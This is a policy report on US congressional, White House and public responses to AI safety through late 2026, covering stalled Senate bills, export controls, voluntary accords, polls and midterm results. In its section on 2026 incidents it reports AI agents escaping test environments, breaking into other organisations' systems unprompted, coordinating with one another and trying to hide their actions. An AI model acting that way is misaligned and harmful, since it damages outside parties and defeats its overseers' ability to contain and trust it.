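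The year-end defense bill is about to include three bills restricting China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. House and Senate leaders agreed to attach them, and the last committee chairman whose approval they needed gave it on December 3, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Negotiators had not released the final text by then. Eastland mentions no safety rules for frontier developers among the AI measures.

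### The Senate talks of September 2026

In 2026, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating an AI safety bill that nobody had yet introduced. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, called it the most likely vehicle for action that year. Thune controlled the Senate's schedule, Cruz chaired the Commerce Committee, and Klobuchar could help bring the Democratic votes needed to reach 60.

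Their draft would create a duty of care, requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The senators considered letting the commerce secretary ask developers for proof of reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). A duty of care leaves the choice of precautions to the company. But if a developer skipped a test for biological weapons that all its competitors ran, officials could argue that it had been careless, even if no rule mentioned that test.

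The government could also block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. It would not need a judge's approval beforehand, but the company could challenge the decision in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) takes these terms from a Reuters report based on Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person close to the talks.

The negotiators had not settled how much power the government should have or who would test the models. Klobuchar said any agreement had to make developers work with government experts on testing. Cruz said the talks were about biological and nuclear threats, a shorter list than the FRONTIER Act's. The draft would also override state laws. Sen. Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's top Democrat, publicly raised concerns on September 9.

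Time was also short. Cruz had canceled a markup before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. In mid-September, Sen. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was pushing a narrower bill for a "kill switch" that companies would control. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that a broader AI bill would be "impossible" before the election and probably after it.

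*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on September 29 that Cruz and Klobuchar agreed there would be no committee action before the election. Cruz said any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session because the two sides had no agreement, and that this frustrated him.

Later that day, Sen. Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass his AI Safety Board bill by unanimous consent. The bill was so new that it had no number. Besides requiring access to new models 45 days before release, it would set up a board inside the Commerce Department to write enforceable technical standards. Developers would report security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours for imminent threats to national security. Warner said every senator he had talked to thought Congress needed to act.

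Cruz's objection was enough to stop the bill. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), he said the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and he warned against legislating hastily.

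The complaint about haste was fair for this bill, since few senators could have studied a text that did not yet have a number. Warner must have known that an objection was likely, but his request made Cruz state his terms in public. Haste is a weaker explanation for the Senate's failure to act all year, because Cruz had been negotiating on the subject for weeks and had canceled his own markup. Cruz's preference for judges seems to reflect a real disagreement. Warner wanted a government board to set and enforce the rules, while Cruz did not want one agency to hold that much power over a company's product.

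The lame-duck markup had not happened by early December. In November, Cruz was already talking about finding common ground on catastrophic risk "in the next Congress", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

### What the White House did instead

Trump signed an executive order on frontier models on June 2, 2026. Newsday (2026) reported that he had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. Under the order, developers may choose to submit their most advanced models for a government security review up to 30 days before release. The Treasury Department, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA were to work out a classified process for choosing and testing the models.

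Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) pointed out that the order gave no role to the Commerce Department's testing center, the one body that already had agreements to test models from five companies. The process was also hard for outsiders to judge, and in September advocacy groups asked Trump, in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), to publish the framework behind it.

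Ten days after the administration signed an order based on voluntary compliance, the Commerce Department imposed export controls, and Anthropic shut off its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Before imposing the controls, officials asked Anthropic to withdraw both models, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, arguing that the flaw was too narrow to justify it.

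White House officials at first said they would allow the models back only if Anthropic guaranteed that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of its frontier models. Security experts said this might be impossible. On June 26 the department let about 100 vetted American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls entirely. Anthropic said it had blocked the technique that started the dispute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that the department could reconsider if the company did not keep its commitments.

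The White House also asked, but did not order, OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of organizations that the White House had vetted, and OpenAI did so. Within a month, the government had twice decided who could use a leading AI model, though Congress had never passed a law specifying when it should.

These executive decisions left some members of Congress concerned and increased the demand for a law. Four House members from both parties asked Lutnick what legal basis he had for the controls. Trahan complained that appointees were choosing who got access with "No law. No process. No oversight."

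On September 29, the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments. The text, which the White House released as a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. Companies are to have internal controls, and internal and external auditors are to assess safety. According to the text, it may "over time" make sense to turn these steps into laws or regulations.

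House Speaker Mike Johnson, who attended the meeting with the executives, spoke approvingly of the industry's principles and promised no legislation. Asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, Trump said, "Because they're outstanding people."

The White House set the accord's first deadlines on December 3. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. These deadlines are much earlier than the FRONTIER Act's would be, but a company that missed them would not break any law.

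### Why the bills stalled

Trump's opposition partly explains why no bill on frontier AI has passed. He has repeatedly said that little regulation is needed, he could veto a bill, and Johnson was unlikely to bring up one that Trump disliked. The veto will matter more in the next Congress, when Democrats will control both chambers but will be far short of the two-thirds needed to override it. But presidential opposition can't explain why Congress passed nothing on frontier models in 2023 and 2024, when Biden was president and asked it to develop AI policies.

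Lack of time only partly explains why the FRONTIER Act has not passed. An election year left it only a few working weeks after July, yet Congress handled a large and controversial bill on energy permits in less time, once enough members agreed on it and the president was willing to sign. Senators introduced that bill in September and advanced it by 73 to 25 on November 9, and the House passed it by 249 to 176 on December 1, according to Down To Earth's *US House passes bill to fast-track energy projects, limit environmental scrutiny* (2026) and Crowell & Moring. It then went to Trump, who praised it.

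Broad agreement in one chamber may not be enough to pass a bill. On September 16 the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill meant to make data centers pay for the power grid upgrades they need. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats blocked it on a 57–43 vote, short of the 60 it needed. A frontier safety bill would also need 60 Senate votes and would have much less support.

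Committee rivalry slows the broadest bills most, which is why Obernolte and Trahan split up their draft. Sen. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, has proposed a select committee on AI to bring the work together. Cruz said taking the issue away from existing committees "makes no sense", and some incoming Democratic committee leaders in the House lobbied against a similar idea to protect their own jurisdictions, according to Lau and colleagues. But the bills that failed in 2024 had already cleared their committees. The FRONTIER Act went to only two committees, and rivalry doesn't explain why neither had held a reported hearing on it.

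Lobbying has clearly stopped at least one AI bill. In 2025 Nvidia led a campaign, with White House support, to remove the Gain AI Act from the defense bill. The act would have given American buyers first claim on advanced chips. Its sponsor, Sen. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists. A successor to the act is among the three bills now attached to the defense package.

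The evidence of industry influence is thinner for frontier safety bills. Industry lobbyists took part in the Senate talks, but companies do not all want the same terms. After the June order, Amodei proposed mandatory testing by outside organizations and said governments should be able to block high-risk releases, which goes further than Cruz had been willing to go in public. The public record does not show that industry pressure was decisive in September.

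In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) blame part of the earlier failure on Sen. Chuck Schumer's private forums of 2023, which left voters with little understanding of the proposals. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations. But openness alone would probably not have been enough, since the 2026 talks failed even though senators argued about AI safety on the Senate floor and in the press.

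Disagreement over what a law should say best fits the record. Committees have voted almost unanimously for research, education and voluntary standards, but members disagree over bills that would let someone overrule a developer. Warner would give the final decision to a board, Cruz to judges, and Kennedy to the company. Sen. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, suggested starting with industry rules and some form of certification. On the day Cruz objected to Warner's bill, Sen. Josh Hawley, also a Republican, called for mandatory testing before release. Compromise is harder over who makes the final decision than over a budget or a deadline.

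State preemption made this disagreement harder to resolve. Cruz considers it necessary to any federal standard, while most Democrats oppose broad preemption, so each side could reject a safety compromise it might otherwise have accepted. Trump's position then made failure less damaging for Republican leaders, because the White House could point to an order and an accord while the bills waited.

### The case against regulating early

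Opponents of early regulation most often argue that it would slow American companies down. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, wrote that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America", NDTV reported. Cruz describes AI as an economic and ideological race with China. If every new model had to wait months for approval, American companies could lose customers and researchers to rivals that did not wait, and the public would get useful models later.

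The argument is somewhat persuasive against a 45-day wait for each model, since companies release new ones every few months. It is more persuasive against licensing or a ban, but weak against reporting and audit rules like those in the FRONTIER Act.

A stronger argument is that lawmakers don't yet know what to require. The safety institutes' first joint test showed that even small differences in testing method can change a model's results. A poor test written into law would encourage companies to pass that test rather than make their models safer. It would also be hard to correct, because if Congress takes more than three years to pass its first law on frontier AI, amending that law might take as long.

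The export controls on Anthropic's models also support the opponents' case, because a new law that gave officials wide power to stop a model might lead to more episodes like this one. Customers lost access while officials insisted on a guarantee that may have been impossible to give. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company, sued because its developers in Canada could not use the models. Dean Ball, who was the main author of Trump's AI Action Plan and later accepted a job at OpenAI, said the government's approval requirements "change constantly and are always a secret".

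But the administration did all this without a new AI law, so blocking legislation did not protect companies from arbitrary decisions. Congress could specify by law what evidence officials need, how long an order lasts and when a judge must hear the case. Cruz's preference for judges is a reason to favor such a law.

Uncertainty about which rules would be good is also a reason to pass at least a modest law now. Congress could require developers to report serious incidents and let outsiders audit them, without yet deciding which models are too dangerous to release. Lawmakers would then have better evidence when they wrote stricter rules. Without these requirements, they must rely on what companies choose to disclose and what reporters find out.

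## How has lawmakers' attention to AI safety changed?

Members of Congress pay far more attention to AI than they did in 2022, but mostly to subjects other than catastrophic risk. Bills and hearings on AI multiplied in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and two open letters about extreme risks. Party leaders then turned to competition with China, while a small group of members kept asking about the risk of losing control of AI. That group grew in 2026, after AI agents broke into other companies' computers, and now includes a few dozen members of both parties. President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson still thought the fears were exaggerated.

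### What the counts show

Most of the available numbers come from Stanford HAI, a Stanford University institute that publishes a yearly survey of AI. In the table, the figures for all AI bills and for committee reports come from the institute's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), and the witness figures come from its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The last row counts only the main federal proposals on severe risks, from the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023 to Sen. Mark Warner's AI Safety Board bill.

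| Measure | Figures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| AI bills introduced in Congress | 171 in 2023; 221 in 2024 | What the bills are about; AI sections inside larger bills |
| Witnesses at AI hearings | 18 in 2022; 131 in 2023; 102 in 2025 | The number of hearings; what members asked |
| Mentions of AI in committee reports | About 74 in 2021–2022; 136 in 2023–2024 | Floor speeches; bills that stay in committee |
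| Main bills on severe risks | 1 in 2023; 3 in 2024; 2 in 2025; at least 6 in 2026 | Minor bills; drafts; how much support each bill had |

The number of AI bills almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, but that count includes bills on any AI topic, from farming to testing models for help with biological weapons. Stanford HAI has not published a matching figure for later years, because its 2026 edition counts only bills that became law. Legis1's *This Week in AI on Capitol Hill* put the total for the 119th Congress at 145 by February 2026, without explaining its method. If the two counts are comparable, members introduced AI bills more slowly than in 2023 and 2024, but they may not be comparable. Congressional Digest's *Congressional Action on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also found 13 new bills in September 2025 alone.

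The witness figures don't isolate safety either. Stanford HAI sorts witnesses into 12 subjects, led by general AI governance (113 witnesses from 2017 to 2025) and national security and defense (74). None of the 12 is catastrophic risk or loss of control. The total counts Sam Altman, who told senators in 2023 that models should pass a test of whether they can copy themselves, the same way it counts a witness on AI in banking.

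The last row of the table comes closest to measuring interest in safety. It stayed low through 2025, while general interest in AI was already high, and then jumped. However, the numbers are small enough that a single active senator can shift them.

*What Washington says about AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used one AI model to collect the public statements on AI of every member of Congress. A second model scored how seriously each member took artificial general intelligence (AGI), how much they worried about a threat to humanity, and how much they focused on China. The models found no substantial statements on AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. Only about 20 members seemed to take AGI seriously.

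The post names 21 lawmakers. Seven of them, including six Republicans, were mainly concerned about losing a race with China. The other 14 had at least some concern about safety, and ten of those were Democrats or independents. The author checked the quotations and some of the scores but called the scores noisy. The list omits Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who later wrote the FRONTIER Act, but includes one congressman largely because he recorded a podcast with a well-known AI pessimist in 2023. It is a single snapshot, apparently from before the incidents of July 2026, so it can't show a trend on its own.

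### After the open letters of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), hundreds of researchers and executives signed the statement, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

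These letters gave members a respectable reason to discuss extinction, but they probably did not cause most of the jump in 2023. Altman's Senate hearing was about two weeks before the second letter, and by then ChatGPT had been public for six months. Stanford HAI attributes the growth in bills to public awareness of AI and the abilities of the new models.

Some members of Congress took up AI safety. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *AI Roadmap* describes three briefings for senators in the summer of 2023, followed by the first classified briefing on AI for the whole Senate. In testimony quoted in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), Anthropic's Dario Amodei told senators that a powerful enough system without safeguards might threaten all of humanity. Rep. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who was studying for a master's degree in machine learning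 in his seventies, argued that Congress could not ignore even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction.

Altman told reporters after his hearing that the senators seemed sincere about passing rules. He said the industry would do what it thought right even if they failed (Bloomberg Government's *AI Threats Confront Eager Congress Grappling With Learning Curve*).

Most members of Congress had more ordinary concerns. At a hearing that July, Sen. Richard Blumenthal said the dangers were "not just extinction, but loss of jobs", which he called more common and harder to solve (Tech Policy Press' *Transcript Senate Hearing on Principles for AI Regulation*). Later in the same Congress, a senator opening a Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee hearing said members had paid considerable attention to AI's public safety risks but less to catastrophic ones, such as AI helping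 terrorists who seek unconventional weapons. The one major proposal of 2023 supports that view, since it dealt mainly with uses such as mortgage decisions and power grids.

### The turn to competition

By early 2025, lawmakers at AI hearings usually asked how the United States could stay ahead. Sen. Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, argued that the most innovative nations in history had also been the strongest militarily and economically. The law firm K&L Gates reported in its *AI Updates* that many members of both parties shared this view. Vice President JD Vance made a similar argument in Paris that February.

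Johnson refused to bring back the bipartisan AI task force that Obernolte and Rep. Ted Lieu had led in 2024, so Democrats formed their own panel in December 2025. Progressive critics objected that some of its members were too close to the technology industry, according to MS NOW's *Progressive critics raise flags about House Democrats' AI panel's conflicts*. When the White House released its legislative framework in March 2026, Republican House leaders welcomed it as a way to "beat China in the global AI race" (EIN Presswire's *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework*).

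The witness data fit this account fairly well. The number of witnesses fell by 22% between 2023 and 2025, though it was still more than five times the 2022 figure. Industry's share of witnesses rose from 27% in the 118th Congress to 37% in the 119th, while academics' share fell from 25% to 15%. A committee that mostly wants to know how to help American companies would invite roughly this mix of witnesses. But companies by then built most of the leading models, so members interested in safety also had reason to call them.

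Some lawmakers remained concerned about losing control of AI. In mid-2025 a House committee on competition with China held a hearing titled "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". Its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, opened with a clip from *The Matrix* and warned of AI escaping human control. Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about surprises from automated AI research. *Congress asks better questions* considered the hearing progress, though it complained that members were still obsessed with beating China. It quoted another observer who thought the hearing was the most serious discussion of AGI that Congress had ever held.

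Sens. Josh Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their testing bill a few months later. The shift toward competition was therefore clear among party leaders and in the choice of witnesses, but it went much less far among members who already worried about safety. Concerns about competition and safety can also go together, since a member who fears that China will build AGI first has accepted that somebody may build it soon.

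### The incidents and warnings of 2026

Members of both parties were openly worried about AI months before the first major incident. A House subcommittee held a roundtable on AI on April 16, 2026, and Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) described the discussion as taking an existential turn. One Republican feared that a model might prevent American troops from using lethal force because it considered this immoral. Rep. Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, doubted that Congress would act in time. Carrier Management (2026) reported that he imagined a future in which "we fast forward ten years, and the house is on fire". Rep. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, was more cheerful and compared one company's automated factories to *Star Trek*.

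On July 15, Rep. Ted Lieu said he was "still freaked out by AI" and could not name a law from House Republican leaders that put any guardrails on it (*Lieu criticizes GOP colleagues for lack of strategy on AI*, 2026). The next day, Hugging Face disclosed a break-in to its systems but did not yet know who was responsible. On July 21, OpenAI announced that the intruder was one of its experimental agents, which had escaped a test environment. According to Lau and colleagues, the agent had also got into other outside systems without being told to.

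The incident looked worse after an outside review in August by METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems. The reviewers found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Some had explored ways to hide their actions, though the reviewers described the actual falsification as small in scale. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their agents had left test environments and entered other organizations' systems.

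These incidents affected Congress differently from the letters of 2023 because a loss of control had already happened, and members no longer had to decide whether to believe a forecast. In July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, also signed a letter saying that society might need the option to buy time.

The warnings became more dramatic in September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and said that the race to build self-improving models could end in human extinction. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, cited people who thought Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the Senate talks on a safety bill, which failed later that month. On September 12, Amodei called for slower development of the most advanced models to allow more time for safety work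 and independent testing. Sam Altman and Elon Musk also supported slowing down.

Johnson replied on CNN the next day that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the companies to write rules for AI (Common Dreams, *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*). On September 15 he added that companies could police themselves and slow down if they wanted to, but that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. Trump called the fears a "hoax". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had enough power over the companies (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

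Johnson is right that AI developers know more about their models than members of Congress do. This is a good reason to leave technical details to experts, but Congress can require tests and reports without designing them, much as it does for aircraft and drugs. The July incident also makes self-policing harder to defend. OpenAI took roughly a week to notice that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, according to a letter from House members, or nearly two weeks, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders' office.

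That letter, dated September 15, came from ten House members led by Beyer. Three were Republicans: Obernolte, Scott Franklin of Florida and Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania. They asked Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries to advance AI legislation quickly and warned that Congress "may not receive another warning shot", according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*. The House was about to recess through the election. The recess began even sooner because Johnson canceled a day of votes, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

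### Who is engaged, and who is opposed

Sanders and Hawley rarely agree on economic policy, but both think AI companies are endangering the public. On September 3, Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios. He also invited colleagues from both parties to a closed briefing that month, whose speakers included Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner who has warned that AI could cause human extinction. Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, called OpenAI's conduct "reckless" and sent Altman 16 questions. Their remedies differ widely, however. Hawley's is a testing bill, which he described as a firmer version of what the Trump administration already does informally.

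The cooperation extends outside Congress. On September 15, Sanders, Trahan and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon appeared at the Pro-Human AI Assembly in Washington. Sen. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, publicly disagreed with Trump's description of the risk as a hoax.

The opponents don't all hold the same view either, and members who agree that AI is dangerous can still oppose the same bill. Trump dismissed the danger itself, and Johnson called warnings that AI could wipe out humanity overstated. Sen. Ted Cruz negotiated on a bill about catastrophic risk, so his objections are about how to address it. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, mainly doubted that there was time for a vote. Senate Republicans did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on September 15, according to several senators, even though Amodei had called for a slowdown three days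 earlier. Gold and Wu (2026) also reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that Anthropic, some Democrats and safety groups feared the Senate talks would let the industry police itself.

### The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus

On November 19, 2026, three House members launched the first congressional caucus devoted to AI safety. Its leaders are Beyer, Moran and George Whitesides, a California Democrat. A caucus is an informal group that any member of Congress can help form. It cannot amend a bill, vote it out of committee or force a company to answer questions.

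The caucus's founders plan to endorse existing bipartisan bills, develop new ones, and give members outside the relevant committees a way to take part. When a serious incident occurs, they intend to bring developers, outside experts and officials together to brief members and staff, according to Rep. George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026). The briefings may be the most useful part of the plan, because few congressional offices have staff who could independently judge a company's account of an escaped AI agent.

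The Record's *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (2026) described it as notable that seven of the 26 other founding members are Republicans, given the White House's opposition to regulation. Including Moran, eight of the 29 founding members are Republicans. *What Washington says about AGI* listed only five of the 29 among the members who took AGI seriously, which suggests that interest has spread, although joining a caucus requires much less conviction than sponsoring a bill.

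The group's breadth could also make it hard for members to agree on anything specific. Whitesides says that doing nothing and banning AI aren't the only options. Yet the founders include Greg Casar, who sponsors the ban on superintelligence, and Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat. The day after the November election, Ansari wrote that Democrats should begin the new Congress with a pause on advanced AI development, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. Obernolte, another founder, wants national rules that companies can accept. Incident reporting is probably the easiest measure to agree on, since it appears in several of their bills and doesn't commit anyone to a view on banning AI.

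### The dispute over a select committee

Some Democrats want a House select committee on AI with subpoena power, which would be stronger than a caucus, when their party takes control of both chambers in January 2027. Lieu and Rep. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist, are leading the push. Foster said AI was consistently one of the top issues voters raised with him and that Congress needed to get involved, LaCasse reported. Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, has not ruled it out, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it.

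In the Senate, John Hickenlooper of Colorado tried to use the contest for Democratic leader to get a similar committee. He withheld his endorsement and wrote to both candidates, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, asking for a plan to regulate AI from the first day. Van Hollen supported a joint House-Senate committee. Ron Wyden of Oregon, the incoming Finance Committee chairman, wanted to see details, and Sanders did not immediately endorse the proposal, according to WFTV. Democrats reelected Schumer on December 1. As of that day, Schumer had not stated his position on the proposal, Lau and colleagues reported.

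Supporters' best argument is that no existing committee fully covers AI safety. A select committee on China held the 2025 House hearing at which members took loss of control most seriously, and its members could pursue any part of the subject. Subpoenas would also let investigators obtain records that companies might otherwise keep private, such as the logs of an escaped agent.

The committee leaders who oppose a new panel have an interest in keeping their power, but their objection also has a practical basis. Select committees can usually only investigate and recommend, while bills still go to the permanent committees. A new panel might therefore hold hearings and publish a report, then depend on the chairs it had bypassed to write the law. Schumer's 2023 forums also ended with the permanent committees left to write the legislation.

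### A comparison with other parliaments

Members of other parliaments also talk about AI more than they used to. Stanford HAI searched the records of 75 countries and territories for legislative sessions that mentioned AI, counting each session once however long the discussion. The total rose from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024. Spain led in 2024 with 314 sessions, followed by Ireland with 145 and Australia with 123. Spain also had the most sessions from 2016 to 2024, with 1,200, and Britain was second with 710.

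Parliaments with higher counts don't necessarily pass more AI laws. In those nine years, Spain passed 11, Britain 10, and the United States 27. The session counts are also biased toward parliaments that meet often and publish complete records. Like the American figures, they don't separate safety from other subjects.

The ten House members who wrote to their leaders can be compared more directly with the roughly 60 British lawmakers who, a year earlier, accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. Britain's parliaments and assemblies have far more members than the House, so the shares who signed differ less than the counts do. But the British signatories were asking a company to keep a specific promise at a time when most American leaders were talking about the race with China.

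## Do voters care about AI safety, and has it affected elections?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast and want the government to keep it under human control, but very few name it as one of the country's most important problems. In an exit poll of the November 2026 midterms, 56% of voters said AI and data centers had mattered a great deal to how they voted. That figure combines concerns about safety with concerns about electricity bills and jobs. Several candidates who wanted strict AI safety laws won, but they were Democrats in a year when Democrats won nearly everywhere. Two rival political networks funded by AI money spent over $100 million, with mixed results.

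### What people tell pollsters

Since 2022, Pew Research Center has used the same wording to ask Americans whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. A 2021 version described AI slightly differently. The figures come from Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults.

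| | Nov. 2021 | Dec. 2022 | Summer 2023 | Aug. 2024 | June 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Equally both | 45% | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
| More excited | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |

Concern about AI rose sharply in the first months after ChatGPT came out and has changed little since. The latest survey ended on June 28, 2026, about three weeks before OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so it can't show whether the attack changed anyone's mind. It also doesn't distinguish people who fear extinction from people who are tired of chatbots.

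Opinion has been less steady on whether AI does more harm than good. In polls by Gallup and Bentley University, the share of Americans who think it does fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). Among adults under 30, it rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

Poll questions about the speed of AI development come closer to safety. In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In the same month, the polling firm Verasight found that 63% wanted to slow AI development and 5% wanted to speed it up.

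Neither result was new. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63% of Americans said this in a February 2026 survey. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that in July 2023, 72% of 1,001 people preferred slowing AI down and 8% preferred speeding it up. YouGov ran that poll for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favors caution, and the wording may have increased support for slowing down. Still, a large majority favored slowing down well before any AI agent had escaped from a laboratory.

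Concern about AI is common in both parties but higher among Democrats. About three-quarters of Democrats told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. Most people in both parties, and about 8 in 10 adults overall, thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. In a February and March survey of 1,330 adult citizens by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), majorities in both parties also said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI.

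Neither party is widely trusted on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, but about 4 in 10 adults trusted neither party with it, and only about half of Democrats thought their own party was better equipped to handle it.

### Where AI ranks among voters' priorities

People can tell a pollster that AI should stay under human control without weighing it against other issues. To find out whether they care enough to vote on it, pollsters need to ask about AI alongside those issues.

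Open-ended questions are the hardest test of how much voters care about AI. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, and some name more than one. In July 2026, fewer than 0.5% named the advancement of computers and technology, the category where Gallup would probably put most answers about AI. The figure never exceeded 1% in the first seven months of the year, according to Gallup (2026). The July interviews ended two days before OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face.

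More people express concern about AI when pollsters ask about it directly. Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public's Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) reports that half of the 5,062 adults in a survey that ended on October 4 were very concerned about AI's role in the economy. About as many were very concerned about people being unable to find work (48%), but far more were very concerned about gas and energy prices (74%) and food prices (73%). In late October, voters' top priorities were the economy, health care and the war with Iran, according to Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Gallup, 2026).

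AI got its best ranking in the AP Voter Poll, a survey of roughly 100,000 midterm voters. About a quarter called AI "crucial" to their vote, according to Boston 25 News' *Inflation, tariffs and a voter revolt* (2026). More than half called government corruption crucial, and about 9 in 10 called the cost of living crucial or major.

The July figure of under 1% and the November figure of 25% are not comparable. The July question asked people to name problems unprompted, and few name more than one or two, while the November question let voters call any number of listed issues crucial. AI probably did become more important to voters over those months, given the news, but the polls can't show by how much.

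People tend to worry more about AI's effect on the economy than about its safety. When a pollster asked voters whether economic disruption or AI falling out of human control worried them more, they leaned toward economic disruption, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI*. In Pew's June survey, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024.

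### What the exit poll measured

The 56% figure comes from an NBC News exit poll. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* splits it into 23% who said "crucial" and 33% who said "major". It describes the question as covering only data centers, while other reports, including The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, describe it as covering both AI and data centers.

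Either way, the question can't isolate safety, because it measures how much AI mattered to a voter but not which part of it mattered or in which direction. A voter whose electricity bill has gone up since a data center opened nearby could truthfully answer "major". So could a voter who expects AI to take his job, one who has read about the Hugging Face attack and wants Congress to require testing, or an electrician who wants a data center built because it would give him two years of work.

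Lau and colleagues wrote that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy. That seems right but incomplete, because many voters may have been voting for cheaper electricity.

NBC could have separated these voters by asking what concerned them about AI. In response to another of its questions, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. That is a little more useful because it shows whether they viewed AI positively or negatively, though the harm they had in mind could again have been unemployment.

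### The votes on data centers

Voters in ten states also decided 41 local measures to restrict data center construction, 21 of them in Ohio. The industry lost all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review of industrial projects. Other trackers counted slightly different numbers of measures, but none found that the industry did well.

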